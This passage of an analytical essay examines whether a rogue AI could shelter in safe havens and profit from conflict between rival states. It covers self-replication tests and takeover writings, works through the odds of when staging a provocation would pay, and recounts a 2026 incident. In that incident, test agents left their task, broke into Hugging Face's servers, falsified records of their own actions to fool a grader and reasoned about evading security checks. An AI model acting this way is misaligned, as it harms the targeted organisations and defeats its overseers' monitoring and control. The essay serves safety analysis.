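Arvia could instead let Belmor's defender search its networks, which would be especially useful if that defender had already learned to recognise the rogue. Arvia would probably refuse, because security software needs deep access to the machines it protects and its maker can change it remotely. The United States worried about this with Kaspersky, a Russian company whose antivirus software ran on many American computers. It ordered government agencies to remove the software in 2017 and banned new sales nationwide in 2024. American customers could switch to other products, so they lost fairly little. Arvia would lose much more by refusing if Belmor's defender were the only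 one that could spot the rogue.

The idea that Arvia might leave a rogue alone for fear of provoking Belmor is conjecture, and governments' actions on their own territory are evidence against it. In January 2024, American officials announced that they had removed malware belonging to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, from hundreds of routers in the United States. A government might be more cautious about servers abroad, where disabling a rival's spying operation looks more like an attack. Intelligence agencies sometimes watch an intruder for months to learn what it wants, which would also leave a rogue undisturbed.

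Even if both states agree that the system is rogue, each may prefer that the other deal with it. The state that acts will reveal some of its own tools, annoy the country that hosts the servers, and take the blame if something breaks. Acting alone may also be ineffective, because if Arvia removes half the copies, it warns the other half.

Finally, a state might protect the rogue on purpose. In 2017, American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, over a hack that affected at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers charged with them, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals. According to the prosecutors, the officers could have detained him but instead used him to get into Yahoo's network. The two officers worked for the FSB unit that was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime.

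A government could make a similar deal with a rogue AI, leaving the AI's servers alone in return for money, stolen secrets or hacking work. This would be riskier than the FSB's deal with Belan, because the government would have less control over the AI than the FSB had over a man it could always arrest, and other states might attack the servers. Isolated or weak governments seem most likely to accept. In parts of Myanmar, militias already protect online scam centres in return for a share of the proceeds. If the AI posed as a human gang, its protectors might not even know what they were sheltering.

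Havens can close when relations between rival states improve, and reopen when they get worse. In January 2022, Russia's FSB said that, at the request of the United States, it had detained members of REvil, a gang that locked companies' data and demanded payment. About six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and in April a Russian official said Washington had closed the channel the two countries had used to discuss such cases.

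### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise is the closest test of how a government might handle a rogue AI that it could mistake for a rival. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs, held over two months from spring 2025 with different participants each time. The participants played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

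| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. The other 33 participants were analysts from RAND and other research organisations.

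In the first turn, a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks were coming in from around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, when the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

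All four groups spent part of the first turn discussing who was behind the attack, because their response depended on the answer. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading. The players saw these options as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation.

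This suggests that an early mistake could be hard to undo. Suppose Washington spends the first week moving forces towards Taiwan and then learns that the culprit is a rogue AI. Chinese leaders would have seen the ships arrive, so when the Americans asked for data from Chinese networks, they would have to consider whether the rogue AI was a cover story for spying. RAND did not test this, because nobody played China.

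Some of the players' other preferences could make the problem worse. They favoured more aggressive responses when they were unsure whether further attacks were coming. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, but Beijing might see those preparations as the start of an attack. They found some no-regret responses, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

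In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack the AI agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group also thought international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and wished a back channel with China on rogue AI already existed. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks needed to organise a response.

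The exercise was easier than a real crisis in two ways. The AI agents didn't try to deceive anyone about who had attacked, and the script revealed the attacker after a week. In a real crisis, American investigators might reach a conclusion that Chinese investigators rejected, or never reach one. Because there was no Chinese team, the exercise also can't show whether Beijing would have refused to help. It is fairly good evidence that Americans with relevant experience would see China as either an enemy or a necessary partner depending on who had attacked, which they didn't yet know.

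### Why one safe haven matters

Suppose some states clean up a rogue AI together and others don't. The rogue has 1,000 copies in the cooperating zone and 1,000 in the divided zone, and in both it adds 30 per cent to its numbers each day. Defenders in the cooperating zone share what they know and remove 50 per cent of the copies each day, while those in the divided zone remove only 20 per cent.

If all these percentages apply to the number of copies at the start of the day, the total is multiplied each day by 1 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 in the cooperating zone and by 1 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1 in the divided zone. After 30 days, the cooperating zone has about one copy left and the divided zone has about 17,000.

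The zones share an internet, so copies in the divided zone can reinfect the cooperating one. Suppose that each day they plant new copies there equal to 1 per cent of their own number.

| Day | Divided zone | Cooperating zone, sealed off | Cooperating zone, with reinfection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,594 | 107 | 190 |
| 20 | 6,727 | 12 | 235 |
| 30 | 17,449 | 1 | 583 |

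With reinfection, the cooperating zone seems to be winning until day 13, when its total reaches a low of about 170. The total then starts to rise, even though the zone's defenders are working as hard as before.

If the cooperating states removed 65 per cent of copies a day instead of 50, they would still have about 390 on day 30. The same improvement in the divided zone, from 20 to 35 per cent, would help far more. Clean-up there would then be faster than growth, leaving about 215 copies in the divided zone and about 15 in the cooperating zone by day 30. States that already cooperate may therefore gain more from helping a rival with its clean-up than from improving their own, but the rival may suspect that the help is a way of getting inside its networks.

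All these rates are invented. Growth of 30 per cent a day couldn't last, because the rogue would run out of machines it could break into. When the average is about one copy, the real number might be zero or three. If it is zero and the zone is sealed off, the defenders have won, but they may have no way to know.

### Conficker and the limits of clean-up

Conficker is a real example of clean-up across many countries. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, and it infected millions of Windows machines after it began spreading in November 2008. Every day it used the date to generate a list of 250 web addresses, where infected machines looked for instructions. Researchers worked out how it generated the list and started registering the addresses before the worm's operators could use them.

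In February 2009, Microsoft, several security companies and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, announced a joint effort that became known as the Conficker Working Group. Within weeks, a new version of the worm was set to generate 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as .com). Individual countries controlled most of these domains, so the group had to persuade organisations all over the world to block addresses, and it largely succeeded. The worm's operators still passed some updates directly between infected machines, but they never made much use of the huge network they had built.

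Removing the Conficker worm went much worse, because it depended on the owners of millions of separate computers, many of whom didn't know anything was wrong. Roughly a million machines still had the worm six years later. That is a net fall of around 0.1 per cent a day, so even the 20 per cent in the divided zone looks very optimistic for home and office computers. Companies that rent out servers could act much faster, because they can switch a customer off.

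Cooperating was also politically easier than it would be against a rogue AI. Sharing the list of addresses revealed nobody's secrets, nobody had to let foreigners into a network to block them, and no government had an obvious reason to protect the worm. Arvia and Belmor could probably cooperate too if they needed to share so little.

Blocking addresses worked because Conficker depended on instructions from people. A rogue AI could decide for itself what to do next, so defenders would have to find and remove its copies, which the working group never managed to do with Conficker.

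### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Safe havens matter much less if a rogue AI can't spread. To copy itself, it would need to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find another computer powerful enough to run them, start the copy, and keep it running unnoticed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built tests for the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself, such as passing an identity check or buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine it ran on.

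These scores don't show that a model could replicate in real conditions. UK AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment, often with simulated banks and cloud companies, and tested the steps one at a time. A model might manage each step and still fail to do them all in sequence while staying hidden. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at the time, and it had no evidence of one trying to replicate without being told to.

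Models have improved a lot since then. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could do the whole job, hacking deliberately vulnerable machines on a test network and copying a model onto them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts and the later Opus 4.6 in 81 per cent. A successful copy could go on to attack another machine. But Opus 4.6 was copying Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A rogue based on a model with secret weights would first have to steal them from the company that trained it.

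Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were cautious about the result, saying the experiment looks more like an early version of a new hacking tool than a rogue AI escaping. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In its tests, models that were equally good at copying themselves posed very different levels of risk when given realistic work.

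A rogue AI might also begin as a weapon. Dubber and Lazar use the term military AI cyber agents for fully autonomous systems that plan and carry out cyber operations. When they wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. They argued that existing AI tools could already handle nearly every stage of a cyberattack. The main exception was deciding independently how to achieve the final goal. They expect governments to rush these agents into service before testing them properly, partly because an agent that could retaliate after its government had been cut off would be a strong deterrent.

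In their account, a single copy of the AI in one data centre would be fragile. Once copies had spread around the world, defenders would have to find every one, because any survivors could replace those that were lost. An agent could also split itself across several machines, although this would make it slower and might make it easier to notice.

Distrust would be a particular problem if the rogue AI were an escaped weapon. The government that built it would know most about how it hides and might have a way to switch it off. To share that knowledge, the government would have to admit that the weapon was its own and show its rivals how its other weapons work.

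### Would the need for computing power give it away?

The strongest technical reason to doubt that a rogue AI could hide for long is that the best models need expensive chips. Most of these chips are in large data centres owned by a fairly small number of companies. They use a lot of electricity, and their owners expect to be paid for their use. Investigators looking for a powerful rogue AI would therefore have far fewer places to search than they had with Conficker.

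Smaller models could run almost anywhere, so closing a data centre wouldn't stop them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with models small enough for cheap household devices, such as unbranded Android TV boxes. One small model got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware the researchers tried. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be able to spread across such devices without help within months.

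The experiments fall well short of showing this in the wild. Zhou and Freeman found that small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them all. GLM-5.2, the larger Chinese model that Hugging Face used for its forensic work, could complete the whole cycle in simplified tests, as could stronger models. *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, points out that GLM-5.2 did so on simulated devices that let anyone in without a password.

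The copies would also spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double, and volny.centrum.cz reports that a small model needed between 28 and 51 hours to get running on a new device. In the clean-up example, growth of 30 per cent a day meant doubling every 2.6 days. If doubling took six days, growth would be about 12 per cent a day, and even the divided zone would fall from 1,000 copies to about 90 in a month, provided its defenders still removed 20 per cent a day. If people cleaned their TV boxes as slowly as they cleaned Conficker off their computers, the rogue could double only every few months and still add copies faster than they were removed.

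A rogue AI running on household devices would not be very powerful, though. Anthropic estimates, according to volny.centrum.cz, that a network the size of Kimwolf, a real botnet, could hold about 133,000 copies. Together they would have no more computing power than about 40 Nvidia H100 chips, while a large AI company has hundreds of thousands of comparable chips. The copies might survive for years, but they would probably struggle to imitate Belmor's defender or work out how Arvia's government would react to a stopped port, because models that could do those things would need data centres.

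A rogue might combine the two, leaving small copies on household devices and running a large one only when it found powerful idle machines. Dubber and Lazar note that some malware already works roughly this way. They also cite several cases in which hackers stole hundreds of gigabytes before anybody noticed, which makes it plausible that a file as big as a large model could reach a new data centre unseen. Staying hidden there is harder, because a running model keeps using chips and electricity that someone else is paying for.

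How much this helps defenders depends on who owns the chips. A company in a cooperative country can investigate unexplained use and cut it off. If the owner is a government that finds the rogue useful, or a company that won't let foreign investigators in, defenders may know where the rogue is and still be unable to remove it. The FBI has this problem with Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian accused of running a network of hijacked computers whose victims lost more than $100 million. The bureau has offered up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest, and its wanted notice lists the Black Sea resort where he was last known to live.

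## Whether a rogue system would gain from conflict among defenders

A rogue AI may have little to gain by stopping the cranes at Arvia's port if its copies are already multiplying on servers that nobody will clean up. A fight between the two defenders could help it, but the attack could also lead investigators to those servers. Step 5 of the argument, that the rogue ends up better off than if it had stayed quiet, depends on whether the potential benefit of a fight outweighs the risk of discovery.

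### What a fight could change

| What changes | How it could help the rogue | How it could hurt the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' attention | Arvia's analysts study Belmor and overlook oddities elsewhere | Both states hire more analysts, who reread old logs |
| The defenders | Each disables servers that the other used for searching | The replacements have wider powers |
| Network rules | The two states stop exchanging warnings | Both block foreign traffic and check who rents servers |
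| Power and computing | No obvious benefit | Attacks and power cuts shut down data centres it uses |
| Willingness to bargain | The losing side may accept help from anyone | The other side may attack whoever helped |

Even a fight that badly distracts the defenders could leave the rogue worse off. In the divided zone of the clean-up example, 1,000 copies became about 17,400 in a month. Suppose a fight halves the defenders' daily clean-up from 20 to 10 per cent, but both governments lock down their networks, which halves the rogue's daily growth from 30 to 15 per cent. Its net growth then falls from 10 to 5 per cent a day, and it has about 4,300 copies after a month.

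The rogue AI systems best able to stage an attack would also lose the most from a war, because they probably need data centres, which are among the first things rivals would attack in a conflict over AI.

### Cortés and his allies

In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, a small force profited from divisions among its opponents. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses the conquest to argue that an AI could take over from a weak starting position. Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an empire of several million people. On the way to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, he lost some of his Spanish soldiers but gained local allies who resented Aztec rule. After fleeing the capital in 1520, he took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city already considering rebellion, and launched a general uprising with the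 Tlaxcalans.

For the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Spaniards were about 1 per cent of the army that won, and they later broke their treaties with their local allies and took control of them as well.

Kokotajlo adds two similar cases. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage, and later allied with some of the Inca generals to capture the capital. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand soldiers and the help of local allies. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents can occasionally conquer a large region.

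Matthew Barnett and other readers replied that disease explained more of the conquerors' success. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war. It had also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought over the throne. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He points out that Afonso succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Afonso took ports, which are easier to take than an empire.

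Technology clearly mattered too, since the Aztecs and Incas had never faced steel armour, horses or gunpowder. Kokotajlo doubts it was enough, because he thinks 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would probably not have conquered Mexico. By his own account he isn't a historian, and three cases can't show how much each cause contributed.

The allies matter most for step 5. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight Tenochtitlan, and they could reasonably have seen Cortés as a useful recruit to their war. Some other cities joined him and later left. Cortés exploited an existing division by openly joining one side. The case supports the idea that a rogue AI could gain from an alliance with Belmor against Arvia. It provides much less evidence about whether a hidden rogue could gain by making the two fight.

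Spanish accounts describe one episode that comes closer. In 1519 Cortés encouraged the Totonacs, who paid tribute to the Aztecs, to arrest the emperor's tribute collectors. He secretly freed two of the prisoners and sent them home to say that he was the emperor's friend. The Totonacs had rebelled and needed his protection, while the emperor had a reason to keep talking to him. If the accounts are accurate, Cortés did provoke a conflict between two other parties, but mainly to gain an ally.

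### What writers on AI takeover have said

Kokotajlo suggests imagining humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, rather than humans fighting robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers.

Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, described how an AI might win such partners in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. If the great powers distrust one another too much to take precautions together, he argued, countries that are behind in AI may give up a lot to catch up. An escaped AI could offer them technology that its original owners had kept to themselves, in return for server farms or workers to build robots. It could start with benefits that the country could check immediately, and warn any government that refused that "others may accept the deal".

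Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he conceded that the AI might pose as a human criminal gang. Shulman replied that the AI would have many governments to approach and could combine offers with threats. He also gave the example of the conquistadors, who formed the core of a coalition whose other members did most of the fighting.

These are deals with one side. A rogue would need the rivals to distrust each other, but not to fight. Shulman also gives reasons for a rogue to prefer a tense peace. A government afraid of falling behind might quickly build automated factories and a robot army, and if hostile AI had already corrupted the software, the government would be building them for the AI. A war could destroy those factories before the AI could use them.

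Shulman expects a rogue AI to favour secrecy at first, because large server farms are few, easy to identify and possible to destroy. But he allows that it might act early if it expected people to replace it with a newer model or discover it while it waited. He also thinks a rogue would have less to fear from a great war once it had hidden facilities that could rebuild industry without people. That would take technology well beyond today's. A rogue would therefore risk losing everything in a war early on, and by the time it could survive one, it might hardly need it.

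*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) comes closest to the idea of provoking both sides. It was written by Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, and Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon* describes it as fictional yet plausible. In the scenario, an AI called U3 secretly takes control of its creators' computers and spreads to rival countries and independent networks. It then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, so that they cannot resist what it does next.

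By that point U3 is already superintelligent and has copies around the world, and war helps it finish a takeover that is well under way. The story therefore offers little support for the idea that a weaker rogue on rented servers would gain from starting a fight. Because it is fiction, it also can't show how likely these events are.

### Would discovery unite the rivals?

If investigators traced the stopped cranes to a rogue AI, Arvia and Belmor would have a common enemy. In the earlier example, two defenders with a combined strength of twenty could use only eight against a rogue. If the discovery persuaded each to cut its reserve from six to two, they could use sixteen, and a rogue with a strength of nine would be badly outmatched.

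In *Common-Enemy Effects*, De Jaegher (2021) reviews research on the idea that a shared enemy increases cooperation. The enemy can be a person, a group or nature. One explanation is that the threat makes each side's contribution more critical.

For example, suppose that each state loses 3 by acting against a weak rogue, and that its effort saves 2 for itself and 2 for its rival. Neither state will act, because it would lose 3 to save 2, even though both would be better off if both acted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) describes defence against a natural threat in the same way when the players' efforts add up.

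Now suppose the rogue is strong enough that each state loses 10 unless both act. If Arvia thinks Belmor will act with probability p, acting saves Arvia 10p on average, but Arvia loses 3 by acting, so it should act if p is above 0.3. The greater danger makes cooperation possible, but only if each state trusts the other enough, and a rogue could still try to undermine that trust.

A rogue AI also differs from a flood or an earthquake because it can choose its victim. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, find that an intelligent attacker changes defenders' behaviour under two conditions. The defenders must set up their defences first and visibly, so the attacker can see who is undefended, and the attacker must be unable to commit to choosing victims at random. Whether joint defence then becomes more likely depends on the details of the game. Rival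 states keep much of their cyber defence secret, so the first condition may not hold.

Experiments with people give some support to the hope that rival defenders would unite. A researcher writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that even hostile groups like each other more when they face a common enemy. In her team's experiments, participants saw speakers' faces or names beside statements about either daily life or a shared threat such as terrorism or disease. A common enemy changed how strongly participants sorted people into "us" and "them".

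The kind of threat also matters. *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, by Miao, Liu and colleagues, found in three studies with 840 participants that threats to safety promoted cooperation between groups, while threats to resources hampered it. *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat*, by the same researchers, found that pandemics and earthquakes promoted cooperation when people thought resources were plentiful. A rogue AI that killed people might therefore unite its enemies more than one that stole computing power or obstructed their trade.

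Other evidence suggests that a common threat can divide rivals. In an online experiment described by Disabled World, Guilbeault and colleagues found that a common enemy could backfire during the polarised politics of 2020, making Americans more likely to accuse their political opponents of being on the enemy's side. Arvia could easily accuse Belmor of the same if the rogue had escaped from a Belmor laboratory or was running on servers that Belmor had been slow to report. *When Fear Breeds Division* (2025) similarly found that people who felt threatened had more negative attitudes towards those with opposing opinions. *Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) refers in its title to the way common threats can help or harm cooperation, depending on how the groups already get along.

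In *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), Myrick found that foreign threats did little to reduce hostility between American political parties. Security crises narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' approval of the president, but the effect soon faded. She also gave 2,500 American adults intelligence reports about threats from China. Reports from nonpartisan experts brought the two parties' views of China closer together, but the same information pushed them further apart when it came with a cue from a party's politicians. If rival states behave similarly, Belmor might believe that Arvia had discovered a rogue AI only after someone both states trusted had confirmed it.

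Most of these studies measured attitudes among ordinary people, often within one country. Governments can cooperate with rivals they dislike, but they can also keep fighting them even when they share an enemy. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war in 1937 to resist Japan, but in January 1941 Nationalist troops attacked the Communists' New Fourth Army while both were still fighting Japan. Discovery would probably hurt the rogue system, especially if it had killed people, but it wouldn't guarantee a joint response.

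### How much risk of exposure is worth taking

Suppose a rogue that grows quietly has a 0.3 chance of achieving what it wants. If it provokes a fight and nobody finds out, the chance rises to 0.5. If somebody exposes it, the chance falls to 0.05. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works. Let e be the probability of exposure. A provocation then succeeds with probability

0.5(1 − e) + 0.05e = 0.5 − 0.45e.

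This is higher than 0.3 only if e is below 0.2/0.45, or about 0.44. The limit changes a great deal with the other numbers.

| Situation | Quiet growth | Undetected provocation | Exposed provocation | Provocation pays if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Defenders are close to finding the rogue | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| The rogue has a secure safe haven | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
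| Only one provocation in four starts a fight | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| The rivals stay divided after exposure | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

How much a rogue AI gains from growing quietly depends on how fast it can spread, how soon defenders are likely to find it, and whether newer AI systems will soon surpass it. A rogue AI that expects to be deleted within days has much less to lose by attacking. One with a safe haven has more to lose, so the distrust among defenders that shelters it also gives it a reason not to start a fight.

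The value of an undetected provocation depends largely on how the rivals react. Governments have let most cyberattacks pass without serious retaliation. In the fourth row, the rogue still has a 0.5 chance if the rivals fight, but three in four provocations start no fight and leave its chance at 0.3, so the average is 0.35. The rogue should then accept only a small risk of exposure. An acute crisis would raise that average because the two states would be more likely to fight.

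The outcome after exposure depends on when the rogue is exposed as well as whether the rivals unite. Investigators might expose it only after Arvia and Belmor had seriously damaged each other. If half of all exposures came that late and left the rogue with a 0.25 chance, its average chance after exposure would be 0.15, and the limit on e would rise from 0.44 to 0.57.

The risk of exposure rises with each staged attack. If each attack has an independent 15 per cent chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 39 per cent after three attacks and 48 per cent after four. In the starting example, a rogue that needed four incidents to start a fight would do better to stay quiet. AI agents have already deceived people in tests and real incidents, but a staged attack on a port would have to fool investigators from two governments.

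The rogue would also have to estimate these numbers, and it might be wrong. If it put e at 0.3 when the true figure was 0.6, it would expect a 0.365 chance of success when its real chance was 0.23. If many rogues faced the same choice, those that attacked would tend to be the ones that underestimated the risk.

### When a deal would serve the rogue better

Both of those plans assume that the rogue must get what it wants against people's wishes. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein asks when the two sides might bargain instead. He uses a standard theory that treats war as a lottery in which each side has some chance of winning everything, but fighting destroys part of the prize.

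Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources. Each side can then expect to get 40 per cent of the original resources from a war (0.5 × 0.8), so any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 per cent is better for both. According to the theory, wars happen when the two sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a bargain.

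In the exposure example, a rogue that stayed quiet had a 0.3 chance of getting everything it wanted. If it cares only about the average outcome, it should prefer a guaranteed deal worth 0.35. But it would have to reveal itself to negotiate, and people might break their promise once they had found it. Suppose it thinks they will keep the deal with probability t, and that if they break it, it will have an exposed rogue's 0.05 chance of getting everything it wants. A deal worth 0.35 is then better than staying quiet only if t is above 0.83, and a deal worth 0.5 only if t is above 0.56.

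People would have trouble trusting the rogue as well. Goldstein expects AI systems to keep getting more powerful, perhaps in sudden jumps, so an AI could demand better terms later. Suppose the two sides divide resources worth 1 this year and 1 next year. The rogue has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year and 80 per cent next year. A war this year would destroy 20 per cent of both years' resources and give the winner the rest.

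If people fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.44. If they wait, the rogue can expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, from a war next year. To avoid that war, people would have to offer it at least 0.64, which leaves them at most 0.36. Even if the rogue gave them everything this year, their total would be at most 1.36. They therefore do better by fighting now, unless the rogue can bind itself to ask for less next year.

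Disagreement about strength is another obstacle. Goldstein points out that AI abilities are hard to measure, that there has been no earlier war between people and AI to learn from, and that both sides might bluff. Many people might also assume that AI could never be a serious opponent and refuse to negotiate. Among other remedies, he suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property and contract rights so that they gain more from peaceful trade.

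His analysis concerns AI systems with roughly human-level abilities and enough collective power to fight a war. A rogue system running on a few rented servers would have little to bargain with, and the governments that found it would probably switch it off. It would do better if it could approach Arvia and Belmor separately. Each might offer it something in return for its help, or for not helping the other, even if the two together would have refused. But if Arvia discovered that Belmor was protecting the system that stopped its cranes, it would have a genuine reason to retaliate.

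## What AI agents have done in real incidents and tests

Step 6 of the argument is that some AI systems will have both the ability and the inclination to set rivals against each other. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence for part of the ability. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and in one case hundreds of agents worked together. The evidence for the inclination is much weaker. The agents seem to have been pursuing assigned tasks or test scores, and no agent is known to have framed a rival or tried to start a conflict.

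### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spend six days examining its records. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

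According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from access to one server to administrator-level control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The agents also organised themselves. One of them sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board while it was active, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. A few agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments that could help only the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it had run for a very long time.

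The conditions were unusual, though. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off. Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A rogue AI on rented servers wouldn't have an AI company paying for thousands of copies. But OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

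### How long it took to find the owner

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and made it public on the 16th. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed an autonomous AI system but didn't know which model had powered it. It named no state or firm as a suspect and reported the attack to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, still named no suspect.

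On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. If Hugging Face had asked whether OpenAI's agents were responsible, the OpenAI employees in that conversation would probably have said no in good faith. Belmor's leaders could be in the same position after the port attack.

Two days later a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its network. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records, along with the same outside account. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

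| Starting point | Days until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|
| First attacker action Hugging Face could recover (9 July) | 11 |
| First compromise of its production servers (11 July) | 9 |
| Last recovered action (13 July) | 7 |
| Public disclosure (16 July) | 4 |

This was faster than in Solar Sunrise, which took three weeks. AI helped Hugging Face reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The reconstruction showed what the attacker had done but not whose system it was. The two companies worked that out by comparing evidence.

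Arvia and Belmor fail to make this exchange in the port example. OpenAI and Hugging Face already did business together and had little to lose by talking. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government whose port had stopped working would be much slower to say that about a rival.

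Luck may have helped too. The alert on 19 July came from later activity by the agents inside OpenAI's network that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left their owner's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to notice, although the server name in Hugging Face's records could still have led investigators to the company.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders handling a separate alert on 5 July didn't realise how much the agents were communicating. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI agents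 had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site as early as May.

If a company with full access to its own records can take weeks to understand what its agents are doing, an honest Belmor might also need weeks to learn whether its defender was responsible, and Arvia might not wait that long.

### Whether the agents disguised themselves

The agents did try to deceive, but their targets were mostly software rather than people. At least a fifth of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in falsifying small parts of it. They were trying to fool the program they thought would mark their test. Agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies.

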